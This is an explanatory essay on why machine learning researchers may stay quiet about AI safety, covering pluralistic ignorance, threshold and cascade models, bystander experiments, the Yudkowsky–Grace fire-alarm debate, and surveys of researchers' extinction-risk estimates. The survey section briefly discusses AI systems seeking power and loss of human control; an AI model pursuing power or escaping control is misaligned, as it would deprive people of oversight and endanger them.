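# Pluralistic ignorance and the slow uptake of safety concerns among machine learning researchers

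## What pluralistic ignorance is, and the gap it might explain

Machine learning is the branch of computer science behind today's AI systems, and AI safety research is work meant to reduce the harm those systems might do. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues how much priority society should give safety research, which the survey defined as any AI work aimed mainly at minimising risks rather than improving what the systems can do. Of the 1,329 who answered, 70% thought it should have a higher priority (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). Yet safety work makes up a small share of AI papers, according to counts of the literature.

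One possible explanation is pluralistic ignorance, a concept from social psychology. It occurs when many members of a group misjudge what most of the others privately think, and act on that misjudgment. An AI researcher might worry about where the technology is going, see colleagues publishing on other things and rarely mentioning the worry, conclude that they do not share it, and say nothing. Those colleagues, who have the same worry, would draw the same conclusion from the researcher's silence.

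Two other explanations compete with pluralistic ignorance. The first is career incentives, which are the pay, jobs, funding, publication, citation and contract terms that reward some topics or statements and penalise others. On this account, a worried researcher may know that colleagues are worried too and still not act because the risk to their own career is too great. The second is sincere judgment, which means that researchers work on what they do because they think safety concerns are weak, premature or hard to make progress on.

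The 70% figure and the small share of papers on safety can be consistent. The question was about society's priorities, and researchers can want more safety research without wanting to do it themselves. They can also want more of it without wanting it to be most of the field's work. If safety made up 2% of papers and every researcher wanted 4%, all of them would answer "more" while still wanting 96% of papers to be about something else. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has described the problem of an advanced AI that gives people what they ask for and not what they want. A majority of respondents rated this problem as at least very important, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. So the two figures leave open whether there is any failure to explain. There is one only if knowing what their colleagues thought, or removing the penalties,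 would change what researchers say or which topics they choose.

### The first studies

The American psychologist Floyd Allport described an "illusion of universality of opinions" in a 1924 textbook, and he and his student Daniel Katz introduced the term "pluralistic ignorance" in a 1931 book. Dale Miller, a psychologist who has worked on the subject since the 1980s, traces this history in *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023). Allport started from the fact that people need to know what those around them habitually feel and do, but have to infer it from limited information that may mislead them.

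Katz and Allport surveyed several hundred students at Syracuse University. According to Simply Psychology's *Pluralistic Ignorance*, each student gave an opinion on contested campus matters and then estimated the typical student's opinion. One question was whether fraternities should admit racial minorities. Most White fraternity members said they had no personal objection, yet most of them consistently voted to keep minorities out. Miller explains that this is puzzling because the tolerant members were the majority. If they had been a minority, the risk of disapproval from everyone else would have been enough to explain their silence. Their other answers showed that they believed they were the minority.

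Richard Schanck, another of Allport's students, found something similar in 1932 in a small community in upstate New York that he called Elm Hollow. Many residents privately disapproved of the church's bans on card-playing and dancing but obeyed them in public. In *The Effects of the Outdoor Action Frosh Trip on Freshmen's Adaptation*, a Princeton thesis that reviews this literature, Wardwell (1999) emphasizes the role of one outspoken church leader, "Mrs. Salt". Hardly anyone contradicted her in public, so church members greatly overestimated how closely her views matched everyone else's.

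Pluralistic ignorance can also make a group seem more liberal than it is. Korte found in 1972 that students at Vassar College, which had a liberal ethos, overestimated how liberal their peers were, and traced this to a conspicuous minority of the most liberal students and faculty. People who express a group's distinctive values strongly are more noticeable than people who hold them mildly. AI researchers could therefore misjudge their colleagues' concern about safety in either direction. They might underrate it because the field's best-known figures are mostly known for building things, or overrate it because a few famous researchers talk to journalists about extinction.

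Still, there is reason to suspect that researchers underrate their colleagues' support for safety research. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* gathers many cases in which private opinion changed but people's beliefs about their group's opinion lagged behind. In the late 1960s, for example, White Americans substantially overestimated how many other White Americans still supported segregation. Opinion among AI authors has also changed since 2016, when only 49% wanted safety research prioritised more. A researcher who formed an impression of the field then and never revised it would now considerably underestimate that support.

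### The silent classroom

Fraternity votes and church rules show that a group can misread itself, but not how someone who is keeping quiet can fail to suspect that the others are too. Miller and Cathy McFarland studied this question in laboratory experiments published in 1987. Their model was a lecture that nobody understands. The lecturer invites questions, nobody raises a hand, and each student concludes that the others have understood.

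Wardwell describes an experiment in which participants sat alone and read a nearly incomprehensible article that they expected to discuss later with a group. The experimenter told them to find her if they had any really serious trouble with it. Nobody went to her, yet the participants guessed that 37% of the others would.

In another experiment, people read the same article in groups of three to eight, and only some groups were invited to ask for help. Again nobody asked, so participants in both conditions saw a room of people reading quietly. Where asking was possible, silence could pass for understanding, and participants rated their own grasp of the article, relative to the others', lower than participants did where asking was not an option. They attributed their own silence to fear of embarrassment and everyone else's to a lack of confusion. This may be because people feel their own embarrassment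 directly but have to guess at other people's. Consistent with this, students in a further test attributed more of the socially inhibited traits on a list of twenty to themselves than to the average student.

The stakes in that room were trivial and the participants had only minutes together, whereas researchers have years of conferences and informal conversations in which to learn what their colleagues really think. The misreading is real, but the experiments don't show how long it lasts as people get to know each other.

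### Drinking at Princeton

Deborah Prentice and Miller looked for a misreading that had lasted, and in 1993 they published four studies of drinking at Princeton University. Alcohol was central to social life there, and most older students belonged to eating clubs that served it free from Thursday to Saturday night. Many students also had reasons for private misgivings, such as having cared for a drunk roommate or having needed that care themselves.

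The two main questions in the initial study were how comfortable students felt with the drinking habits at their university and how comfortable they thought the average undergraduate felt. Students rated their own comfort much lower than the average student's. Any one student may well be right about this, but the group can't be. If the sample is representative, the mean of the students' own ratings is the average student's comfort, so any difference between the two means is error. Students also overestimated how uniform their peers' opinions were, so they imagined a norm with nearly universal support.

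Two obvious objections were that everyone had answered about themselves first and that "the average student" is a vague figure. Prentice and Miller therefore ran the comparison again, varying the order of the questions and asking about the students' friends instead, and still found the difference.

They then looked for consequences by questioning second-year students in September and again about eight weeks later. Over the term, the men's private attitudes shifted toward the position they wrongly attributed to the average student, while the women's did not. The last study concerned a recent campus ban on beer kegs. Students believed the average student was more hostile to the ban than they were, and those who felt out of step were less willing to collect signatures or spend hours on a protest. They also seemed more detached from the university, judging by their plans to attend reunions and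 donate money. This is a correlation, and students with mild feelings about kegs have less reason to protest anyway. Prentice and Miller had hypothesized something stronger, that feeling deviant would hold students back whatever they thought of the ban.

*Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) cites an earlier survey that illustrates the mismatch. Perkins and Berkowitz asked students to choose, from five statements about drinking, the one closest to their own feelings and the one closest to the general campus attitude. Almost two thirds chose a moderate statement for themselves, one that tolerated getting drunk occasionally as long as it did not interfere with grades or responsibilities. Fewer than 20% chose either of the two more permissive statements as their own view, but over 60% chose one of those two as the campus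 view.

Psychologists distinguish a descriptive norm, which is what people do, from an injunctive norm, which is what they approve of. Schroeder and Prentice specify that the Princeton students were wrong about the injunctive norm. An AI researcher who leafs through a conference programme and concludes that few colleagues work on safety is right about the descriptive norm, but may be wrong to infer that few think such work is worth doing.

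### Neighbouring ideas

Preference falsification means publicly stating a view that differs from one's private view to avoid expected social or material penalties. It often leads to pluralistic ignorance, since people who hide their opinions mislead others about what they think, but either can occur alone. A company's staff may all praise the chief executive's plan even though they all know that their colleagues think it is foolish. Conversely, members of a large group can misjudge what the group thinks without anybody hiding anything, because they only ever see an unrepresentative few. This could plausibly happen in machine learning, a field with thousands of authors on several continents.

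The false consensus effect is the tendency to think other people's views are more like one's own than they are. Miller's review treats it and pluralistic ignorance as different measurements that can both be positive at once, which is more useful than Simply Psychology's description of them as mirror images. False consensus is a correlation between people's own beliefs and their guesses about others' beliefs, while pluralistic ignorance is measured by the error in the average guess. Suppose 70 of 100 researchers are concerned about AI risk. If the concerned researchers guess that 45% of their colleagues are concerned, and the rest guess 25%, each group sees the field as more like itself than the other group does. The average guess is 39%, which is 31 points too low.

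Miller adds that this kind of projection cancels out across a group. That holds when the camps are the same size and err equally. If 70% of a group is concerned, and the concerned guess 85% while the unconcerned guess 55%, both camps are off by fifteen points, but the average guess is 76%. A concerned majority that projects its own view onto others therefore tends to raise the average guess. If a survey finds that people underestimate concern, they do so despite this upward bias.

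Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's spiral of silence, from 1974, is a theory of how opinions disappear from public view. People who think they are in the minority go quiet for fear of isolation, their silence makes the other side look bigger, and still more people go quiet. They may be right that they are in the minority, but if they are wrong, the spiral is one way for pluralistic ignorance to grow. Once it has grown, meeting more people does little to correct the mistake, because they are already conforming.

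Slow uptake can also come from plain disagreement. A field can contain people who take AI risk seriously and people who think the whole discussion is confused, with each camp having a fair idea of the other's size. The field's output then reflects what its members believe, not a mistake about what their colleagues believe. Only evidence about private views can show whether people who seem unconcerned are secretly concerned, though an observer who shares the concern may be tempted to assume they are.

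### What a claim of pluralistic ignorance has to show

A claim that pluralistic ignorance explains a group's behaviour is justified only if a perception gap has been measured and the behaviour depends on the mistaken belief.

The perception gap is the average guess at the share of a group that holds a view, minus the share that does hold it. Measuring it takes a representative sample and two questions, one about the respondent's own view (a first-order belief) and one about the views of others (a second-order belief). Sparkman and colleagues measured the gap for climate policy in the United States in 2022. According to Simply Psychology's summary, about two thirds to four fifths of Americans supported the major policies, while the average guess was well under half.

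Some of a gap like that can be an artefact. People who have no idea what others think may answer "about half". If half the researchers in a field know that 70% of their colleagues are concerned and the other half guess 50%, the average guess is 60%, and a ten-point gap appears although nobody believes the concerned are a minority. This matters because, in Miller's account, a pluralistically ignorant group is confidently wrong about where it stands, rather than unsure. Respondents may also shade their own answers to look thoughtful, even anonymously, and a sample that over-represents the concerned will inflate the measured share with which the guesses are compared. A convincing gap is large, and ideally the average guess puts the majority view below 50%.

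Even a large gap does not show that the misperception affects behavior. A researcher who badly misjudges colleagues' views might learn the truth and still carry on as before, because the employer sets the research agenda or because the researcher has no promising idea for a safety project. Correlations, as in the keg study, are weak evidence that the belief matters, since people who have decided to do nothing may find it comfortable to suppose that nobody else cares. Following the same people over time gives better evidence, and correcting the belief and observing what happens gives the best. Schroeder and Prentice reasoned that the drinking norm would lose its force if students knew how few of their peers privately supported it, and tested this by telling new students about the misperception.

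### What the three explanations predict

Pluralistic ignorance, career incentives and sincere judgment can each lead a field to publish little on safety and seldom talk about it. The three explanations differ in what they predict researchers will say in private, guess about their colleagues' views, and do after leaving an employer or learning what their colleagues really think.

| Explanation | Anonymous answers | Guesses about colleagues | Behaviour after leaving a job | Behaviour after the true distribution is published |
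|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralistic ignorance | Concern is much more common than public conduct suggests | Clearly too low | Little change, unless the move brings better knowledge of what colleagues think | More people speak up, and some change topic |
| Career incentives | Concern is much more common than public conduct suggests | Roughly right | People speak more freely or change topic once the old employer's pay and contract terms no longer bind them | Little change while the penalties stay in place |
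| Sincere judgment | Concern is weak, or people want the work done but do not rate it as the best use of their own time | Roughly right | Same views and same topics as before | Little change, apart from a few who treat colleagues' opinions as evidence and reconsider |

Asking researchers to guess their colleagues' views is the best way to distinguish pluralistic ignorance from rival explanations, and the best test of career incentives is whether people speak out after leaving a job. Both tests have flaws. In the second, the people who leave a company and then speak out probably don't represent everyone who worked there, because the most worried have the most reason to go. People who leave also still have to worry about their next employer, reviewers and funders.

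The table's rows also overlap. The penalty a researcher faces for talking about AI risk depends partly on what the members of a hiring committee think, and partly on what they suppose their colleagues would think of them for hiring that researcher. If the committee members are privately sympathetic but each believes the others are not, the penalty is real but depends on a mistaken belief. Publishing the true distribution of views could then weaken the incentive to stay quiet, though perhaps slowly, as committee members learned that they had misjudged each other.

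A sincere judgment can also begin with a misreading of what others think. The men at Princeton ended the term with attitudes closer to the norm they had imagined, and Miller notes that pluralistic ignorance sometimes disappears this way, when private opinion shifts until most people really do hold the view they had attributed to the majority. A young researcher who sets aside a worry because nobody else seems to share it may no longer have it ten years later. A survey at that point would correctly record a sincere judgment. Finding out whether a misreading of colleagues had helped form it would have required asking the researcher, at the start, both what they thought and what they believed their colleagues thought.

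## How a concerned group can stay silent: models and the smoke-filled room

Consider a researcher who is deciding whether to raise a worry about AI with colleagues, or whether to switch to a safety topic. As an illustration, suppose the researcher acts only if

v > F + s(1 − p)

where v is the strength of the researcher's concern and F is a fixed career cost, such as a lost grant or a thinner publication record, that does not depend on what colleagues think. The last term is the social cost of dissent. It equals s when the researcher believes that no colleague agrees, and it shrinks to zero as p, the believed share who agree, rises to 1. Silence from sincere judgment means that v is low, silence from career incentives means that F is high, and silence from pluralistic ignorance means that p is low although the true share is high.

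Suppose a researcher's concern (v) is 4, the fixed career penalty for speaking up (F) is 1, and the added penalty if every colleague disagrees (s) is 5. If the researcher believes that a share p of colleagues agree, the expected penalty is 1 + 5(1 − p), which is below 4 only if p is above 0.4. If 70% of colleagues agree but the researcher thinks 30% do, the expected penalty is 4.5 and the researcher stays silent. Learning the true figure lowers it to 2.5, and the researcher speaks. If the career penalty were 4, or the concern only 1, learning the true figure would change nothing, because the researcher would stay silent even if every colleague agreed.

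| Situation | v | F | s | Acts if p is above | Believing 0.3 | After learning 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong concern, low career cost | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.4 | Silent | Speaks |
| Strong concern, fairly high career cost | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0.8 | Silent | Silent |
| Strong concern, very high career cost | 4 | 4 | 5 | Never acts | Silent | Silent |
| Weak concern, low career cost | 1 | 1 | 5 | Never acts | Silent | Silent |

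A researcher with a career penalty of 3 has misread colleagues, which raises the penalty they expect for speaking, but correcting the misreading would not be enough to make them speak. Moving p from 0.3 to 0.7 changes the behaviour only of people for whom (v − F)/s lies between 0.3 and 0.7. People above that range were already speaking, and people below it stay quiet either way. So if few people fall in that range, researchers could badly misjudge their colleagues' views without much effect on who speaks.

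Researchers also need more colleagues on their side to switch topics than to speak up. A remark over lunch carries almost no career risk, while abandoning a research programme can set someone back years. Correcting researchers' beliefs about their colleagues' views might therefore get them talking about AI risk without changing what they work on.

The rule treats v as independent of p, though a researcher may reasonably count colleagues' opinions as evidence about the danger. It also gives every colleague the same weight, though a doctoral student may care more about one supervisor's opinion than about a thousand strangers'.

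### Waiting for others to go first

Researchers can't observe p, so they have to estimate it, partly from how many colleagues speak up. One person's silence therefore makes the next person's more likely. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter studied decisions like this, whose advantages and drawbacks depend on how many others act. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. If researchers judge p only by who is speaking, the researcher with v at 4, F at 1 and s at 5 has a threshold of 40%, so no one would speak first in a field made up entirely of such people.

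Granovetter's example is a crowd of 100 people, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the window still breaks, but nobody else joins. Newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker among them, though the two crowds differ by a single person. Granovetter concluded that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes".

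If r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at time t, and G(x) is the share with thresholds of x or less, then r(t + 1) = G[r(t)], and the process stops where G(r) = r. Granovetter also considered bell-shaped distributions that all had an average threshold of 25. In this model, the riot stops at about 4 people when the standard deviation is 12, but nearly everyone joins when it is 13, because the wider spread gives a few more people very low thresholds.

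The crowd could stop at one rioter even if its members knew one another's thresholds exactly, because the next-boldest people each need two others to act. There are two such people, and if they found each other and joined the rioter together, they would set off everyone else. A joint letter can work this way if the organisers publish no names until enough people have signed. Knowing colleagues' views accurately would then help mainly by showing people whom to approach.

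According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on similar models in the same period, found that the same set of preferences can have several stable outcomes. The same private opinions might therefore lead a field to settle into either silence or open discussion, depending on where it started.

Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don’t Tell Us*, points out that a person's threshold plausibly depends more on people in the same social network than on strangers in a distant city. A researcher in a laboratory where half the members talk about AI risk faces a different choice from one in a laboratory where nobody does, whatever the proportion across the whole field. Centola (2013) adds that a critical mass is harder to form in a large population whose resources are fairly evenly spread, because the people who want to start something have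 little to offer and must organise themselves. Machine learning is a large field, but its money and prestige are concentrated in a few companies and laboratories, so a well-placed first mover could have more influence than one in a field where they were evenly spread.

### Hidden views and copied choices

The economist Timur Kuran combined his idea of preference falsification with thresholds to explain why the Eastern European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. In his account, people weigh the discomfort of hiding a view against the penalty for stating it, and the penalty falls as open opposition grows. Since people see only what others say in public, nobody knows how close the society is to a sudden change. A minor event can prompt a few people to speak out, which makes it safer for others to follow, and public opinion can reverse within weeks although private opinion has hardly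 changed.

If AI researchers were in this position, talk of risk would stay rare for years and then spread fast. But a sudden spread would be weak evidence for the theory, because a striking new AI system could change many people's private opinions at once. After any upheaval, it is also easy to choose thresholds that would have produced it. Slee complains that commentary about "Facebook revolutions" derives from the work of Granovetter, Schelling, Kuran and the political scientist Susanne Lohmann, but has lost important parts of it.

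In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described how a group can go wrong even when no one hides anything. They called this an informational cascade. Suppose researchers decide one after another whether to work on a possible danger. Each has a private hint about whether the danger is real, and the hint is right 70% of the time. Each can also see what earlier researchers chose, but not what hints they had.

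The first researcher follows the hint. The second does the same if their hint matches the first's choice, and otherwise tosses a coin because the evidence is evenly balanced. If both decide against the topic, the third should too, even with a hint that the danger is real, because the earlier choices slightly outweigh one hint. Everyone after that is in the same position, so their choices add no information, and a thousand people agreeing is no stronger evidence than the first few choices. If the danger initially had an even chance of being real, the group settles on the wrong answer about a quarter of the time.

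People in a cascade have taken others' behavior into account, so their private assessment matches their own conduct, and an anonymous survey would record it as sincere judgment. Kuran's account fits better where survey respondents express much more concern than their field does in public. A cascade also requires people to see others' choices without the reasons, whereas researchers publish arguments that others can check. The cascade model fits better for people who never read those arguments and take a topic's low standing as a sign that somebody else has examined it and found little there.

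### When everyone knows and still nobody acts

A group can also stay silent when all its members are concerned and know that the others are too. Each wants the problem solved but would prefer that somebody else do the work, which economists call free-riding.

Suppose each member of a group gains 2 if anyone raises an alarm, and each person who raises it loses 1. A member who speaks is sure of a net gain of 1, while a member who stays quiet gains 2 if someone else speaks and nothing otherwise. Suppose also that everyone speaks with the same probability, and that nobody could do better by changing their own. The chance that none of the others speaks must then be one half, because only then do speaking and staying quiet have the same expected gain. In a group of two, each member therefore speaks half the time, and both stay quiet a quarter of the time. In a group of 100, each speaks less than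 1% of the time, and there is almost a 50% chance that nobody speaks.

In the decision rule, v should therefore measure what researchers expect their own action to add, which may be little even if they think the danger is grave. Publishing the true distribution of views could then backfire, because a researcher who learns that 70% of colleagues want more safety research might conclude that enough others will do it. The analogy with an alarm is imperfect, though, since a single call can alert everyone, while the field's safety work is too much for one researcher to finish. If little of that work is under way, one more researcher may still add a lot.

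The closest experimental parallel is *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968). Participants overheard what sounded like an epileptic seizure, and believed either that they alone could hear it or that one or four others could hear it too. Of those who thought they were alone, 85% reported it, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. Participants could not see the others, so nobody's calm expression could have misled them. Darley and Latané attributed the difference to diffusion of responsibility, meaning that each person felt less obliged to act when others could act instead.

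### The smoke-filled room

In another 1968 experiment, Latané and Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke. When a student sat with two of the experimenters' confederates, who ignored the smoke, only 10% did. In five of eight groups of three ordinary students, nobody reported it, though the smoke grew thick enough to make them cough.

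If each of three students had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke regardless of the others, at least one would report it in 98% of groups. In the experiment, someone reported it in three of eight groups. The comparison with the confederates is less informative, because deferring to two people who seem untroubled can be quite sensible. In the groups of ordinary students, each person's calm may have reassured the others even though none of them knew anything about the smoke.

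Participants who had not reported the smoke told the experimenters that they had rejected the idea of a fire. Many thought it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested a "truth gas" that would make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Almost all said they had paid little attention to the others in the room. Either they didn't want to admit they had been afraid, or being among calm people had changed what they believed. If their beliefs did change, they resemble the men at Princeton, whose attitudes moved toward the drinking norm they had imagined, more than they resemble AI researchers who report a concern in private and seldom mention it at work.

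Kinateder and Warren (2016), in *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, tested how a companion's reaction to a fire alarm affects whether people leave the room, and whether virtual reality gives similar results. They gave 150 participants, half in a real laboratory and half in a virtual copy of it, a dummy image-matching task and set off a fire alarm after ten minutes. Of the 50 participants who had no companion, 26 left. Only 9 of 50 left when a confederate ignored the alarm, while 38 of 50 left when the confederate walked out.

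Participants rated the risk afterwards, and the ratings did not differ significantly between the three conditions or help to predict who had left. This suggests that people can set aside their own assessment and follow a companion. *Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited* raises this possibility, but also suggests that passive company may make the danger seem smaller. The evidence is tentative because participants rated the risk after deciding whether to leave, and the difference in ratings between conditions fell just short of significance. The same review cites a study in which experts relied less on information from other people than untrained participants did. Machine learning researchers are experts on how AI systems work, but that may not make them experts on whether those systems could cause a catastrophe.

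The presence of other people discourages helping less when the danger is obvious. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled studies with over 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, and by less in situations that people saw as dangerous. In one study described in *The Psychologist*, participants saw a man become violent toward a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50% of those who were alone went to help, against 6% of those with a companion. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%. Worries about future AI systems are more like the smoke in the smoke-filled room, which people could explain away, than like the threat from the large man.

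### Yudkowsky's argument about fire alarms

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has warned about advanced AI since the early 2000s, applied the smoke experiment to AI in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people across the full range of intellectual tasks. Yudkowsky was responding to people who thought it was too early to work on AGI safety and planned to start once AGI was clearly close.

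He first claims that the students in the smoke suffered from pluralistic ignorance. To avoid looking panicky, each tried to appear calm while checking how the others were reacting, and saw them doing the same. The experiment can also be explained in other ways. His earlier essay, *Bystander Apathy*, gives diffusion of responsibility as one of two main causes of inaction in groups. Each of the three students could have left it to the others to report the smoke, and in the seizure experiment people held back even when they couldn't see anyone else's face.

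Yudkowsky then argues that fire alarms work by creating common knowledge: everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. He says an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, yet people leave because they know they won't look foolish. Kinateder and Warren's results count against this. Their alarm was loud and unmistakable to both people in the room, but a companion who ignored it still cut the number leaving from 26 to 9. Those totals combine a real room and a virtual one. Fewer people left the virtual room overall, but the passive companion had a stronger effect in the real room.

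According to Yudkowsky, no event short of AGI itself will serve as an alarm, because people can always argue about what a new result means. Experts can also misjudge how close a breakthrough is, as Enrico Fermi did in 1939 when he was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one. So far, events have supported Yudkowsky's claim. People had proposed chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as signs that AGI was near, and *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* notes that AI reached these milestones without most people treating them that way. It suggests that a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad could be an alarm if people agreed beforehand on what it would mean. In July 2026, AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* that the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had announced perfect scores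 for their systems, but there was no such agreement in place.

He also describes a conference panel where most of the well-known AI researchers on stage agreed that AGI was very far off, while two kept quiet. From the audience, he asked the panel to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two panellists gave tentative answers. Yudkowsky took this to mean that the panellists who agreed had been saying what the audience wanted to hear, without basing it on any model of progress. But the question may have been hard to answer on the spot, and people can sincerely believe that AGI is distant without being able to name a task that AI will be unable to do for two years.

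Finally, he suggests a test for people who have not acted because they feel too unsure about when AGI will arrive. They imagine holding the same estimate in a world where everyone else shares it and agrees that it calls for a particular policy. If that feels very different, he argues, their hesitation is not really about the estimate. In the decision rule, this means setting p to 1 and checking whether the researcher would now act.

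If the whole world agreed that safety work was urgent, more than p would change. There would be jobs and grants for it, which lowers F, and so much agreement would itself be evidence of danger, which raises v. A researcher held back only by the lack of a salary would also find the imagined world very different. One reader who commented on Yudkowsky's essay thought AGI was further off than he did, and wrote that productive safety work was already possible. They worked on applications "mainly because it's the job I can do", a reason that has nothing to do with what colleagues believe.

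### Grace's reply

Katja Grace, who also led the 2023 survey of AI authors, answered in *Beyond fire alarms* (Grace, 2021). She agrees that people who fear looking foolish respond too slowly to risks, but doubts that they are waiting for an alarm or that one would free them to act. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the participant who sat among actors still stayed put while an alarm rang. In her view, alarms mostly work by waking people up, carrying the authority of a school or employer, or giving someone who already wants to check for a fire a respectable reason to do so.

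She argues that concern usually builds step by step. Somebody casually asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, another person says yes, and a third goes to look. Worry about recombinant DNA began with a few people and led to the Asilomar conference, though other scientists opposed them until the end. She suggests that small groups were already investigating the threat to the ozone layer before a 1976 report from the US National Academy of Sciences confirmed the danger and bans on the chemicals followed. Support for safety research among surveyed AI authors has also grown since 2016 without a single decisive event. This growth is hard to reconcile with total paralysis, but a change in survey answers is weak evidence of whether people acted on them.

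Grace also asks whether the group in the smoke-filled room was wrong. Three people together have more information than one, and people on their own may be too jumpy. Researchers don't put participants in real danger, so the students who stayed in their seats were right. The experiment can show that being in a group changes behaviour, but not whether people judge danger better alone or together. Similarly, someone would have to know how large the risk from AI is before calling the field's reaction too weak.

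She is also not convinced that people are hiding fear. She expects she would find it nearly as hard to leave a room full of people doing a questionnaire if hundred-dollar bills were falling past the window. Standing out is uncomfortable in itself, and walking out can look like a bid to lead the group. If that is also true of researchers, a young scientist might avoid safety for the same reason as any other unusual topic, and making safety work ordinary would help more than proving that the danger is real.

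Once a few people have gone first, the social pressure may reverse. Grace describes how people who leave a building can form a camp, approving of one another and mildly scornful of those still inside. A researcher who joins such a camp faces disapproval for seeming unconcerned. The s in the decision rule then depends on whose opinion the researcher cares about, and a divided field could look quiet to one camp and alarmed to another.

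Her remedies include someone willing to go first, discussion in pairs or small groups before large ones, cautious policies written well before anyone has to act on them, and evidence that a nervous person can cite, such as surveys of researchers. The effect of the companion who walked out in Kinateder and Warren's experiment supports the first of these. She adds that an announcement by somebody famous may do more than a technical result to make a worry respectable. Public attention to AI risk did surge after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning in September 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety.

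### What silence alone can't settle

The models show that most people in a field can be concerned and still say little, but not that this happened in machine learning. The same silence could result from a low v, a high F, a mistaken p, a gap in the thresholds or a habit of leaving the work to others. If we know only how rarely researchers publish on safety, we can choose parameter values that fit any of these explanations.

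## What researchers say about AI risk in anonymous surveys

The field's silence has many possible explanations, so it helps to ask researchers privately how worried they are. The longest-running survey to do this is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The latest published results are from October 2023, when Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone who had published in the previous year at five leading conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and whose address they could find. They told recipients that the results would be anonymised and offered $50 for taking part. They received 2,778 responses, a rate of about 15%.

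### The chance of catastrophe

Grace and colleagues define high-level machine intelligence as the stage when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked every respondent to suppose that this stage would one day be reached, and then to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also received one question, chosen at random from three, that was more directly about extinction.

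| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction, once high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Future AI advances causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing the same | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
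| Future AI advances causing the same within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high estimates. On the general question, Grace and colleagues report that one in ten respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 25% or more.

Of the respondents, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction. Nearly two thirds of all respondents gave some probability to both the best and the worst outcome. They were also unsure whether AI systems would seek power, which is one of the main routes to disaster. Grace and colleagues listed eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043, and taking actions to attain power was the only one that the median respondent thought less than 50% likely.

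The exact percentages deserve little weight. Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet respondents asked about loss of control gave a higher median and mean than those asked about AI advances in general. The difference between the means is more than two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in who received which question. Naming a specific mechanism may make a disaster easier to picture.

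Forecasts of when AI would match people varied even more with the wording. Respondents asked when machines would outdo humans at every *task* gave a 50% chance by 2047, while those asked when machines could take over every *occupation* gave a 50% chance only by 2116. Grace and colleagues point out these effects and cite an earlier study in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over the future. The graduates' estimates differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked, and were far lower when the researchers gave examples of the odds of rare events.

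Some of the 2023 forecasts now look inaccurate. Respondents gave AI an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. Three years later, Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge had released a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, which he found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. Inaccurate forecasts can still show what researchers believed, which is the question here. The answers show that most AI authors in 2023 did not dismiss extinction, but they can't show whether a typical respondent's considered view was nearer 1% or 10%.

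### How opinion has moved since 2016

Respondents' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which came before and after the launch of ChatGPT, the share who put the chance at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. Answers to the direct questions about extinction hardly changed. Over the same period, respondents brought forward their forecast for high-level machine intelligence by 13 years, but on average they did not become more worried that it would end in catastrophe.

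In a separate 2019 survey, whose main report appeared in 2021, Baobao Zhang and colleagues contacted 2,652 researchers who had published at two of the same conferences, and 524 took part. According to Grace and colleagues, the median respondent put the probability of an extremely bad outcome at 2% and of an extremely good one at 20%. The difference between 2% and 5% could reflect a real dip in concern, a different mix of respondents, or people's tendency to choose round numbers when guessing.

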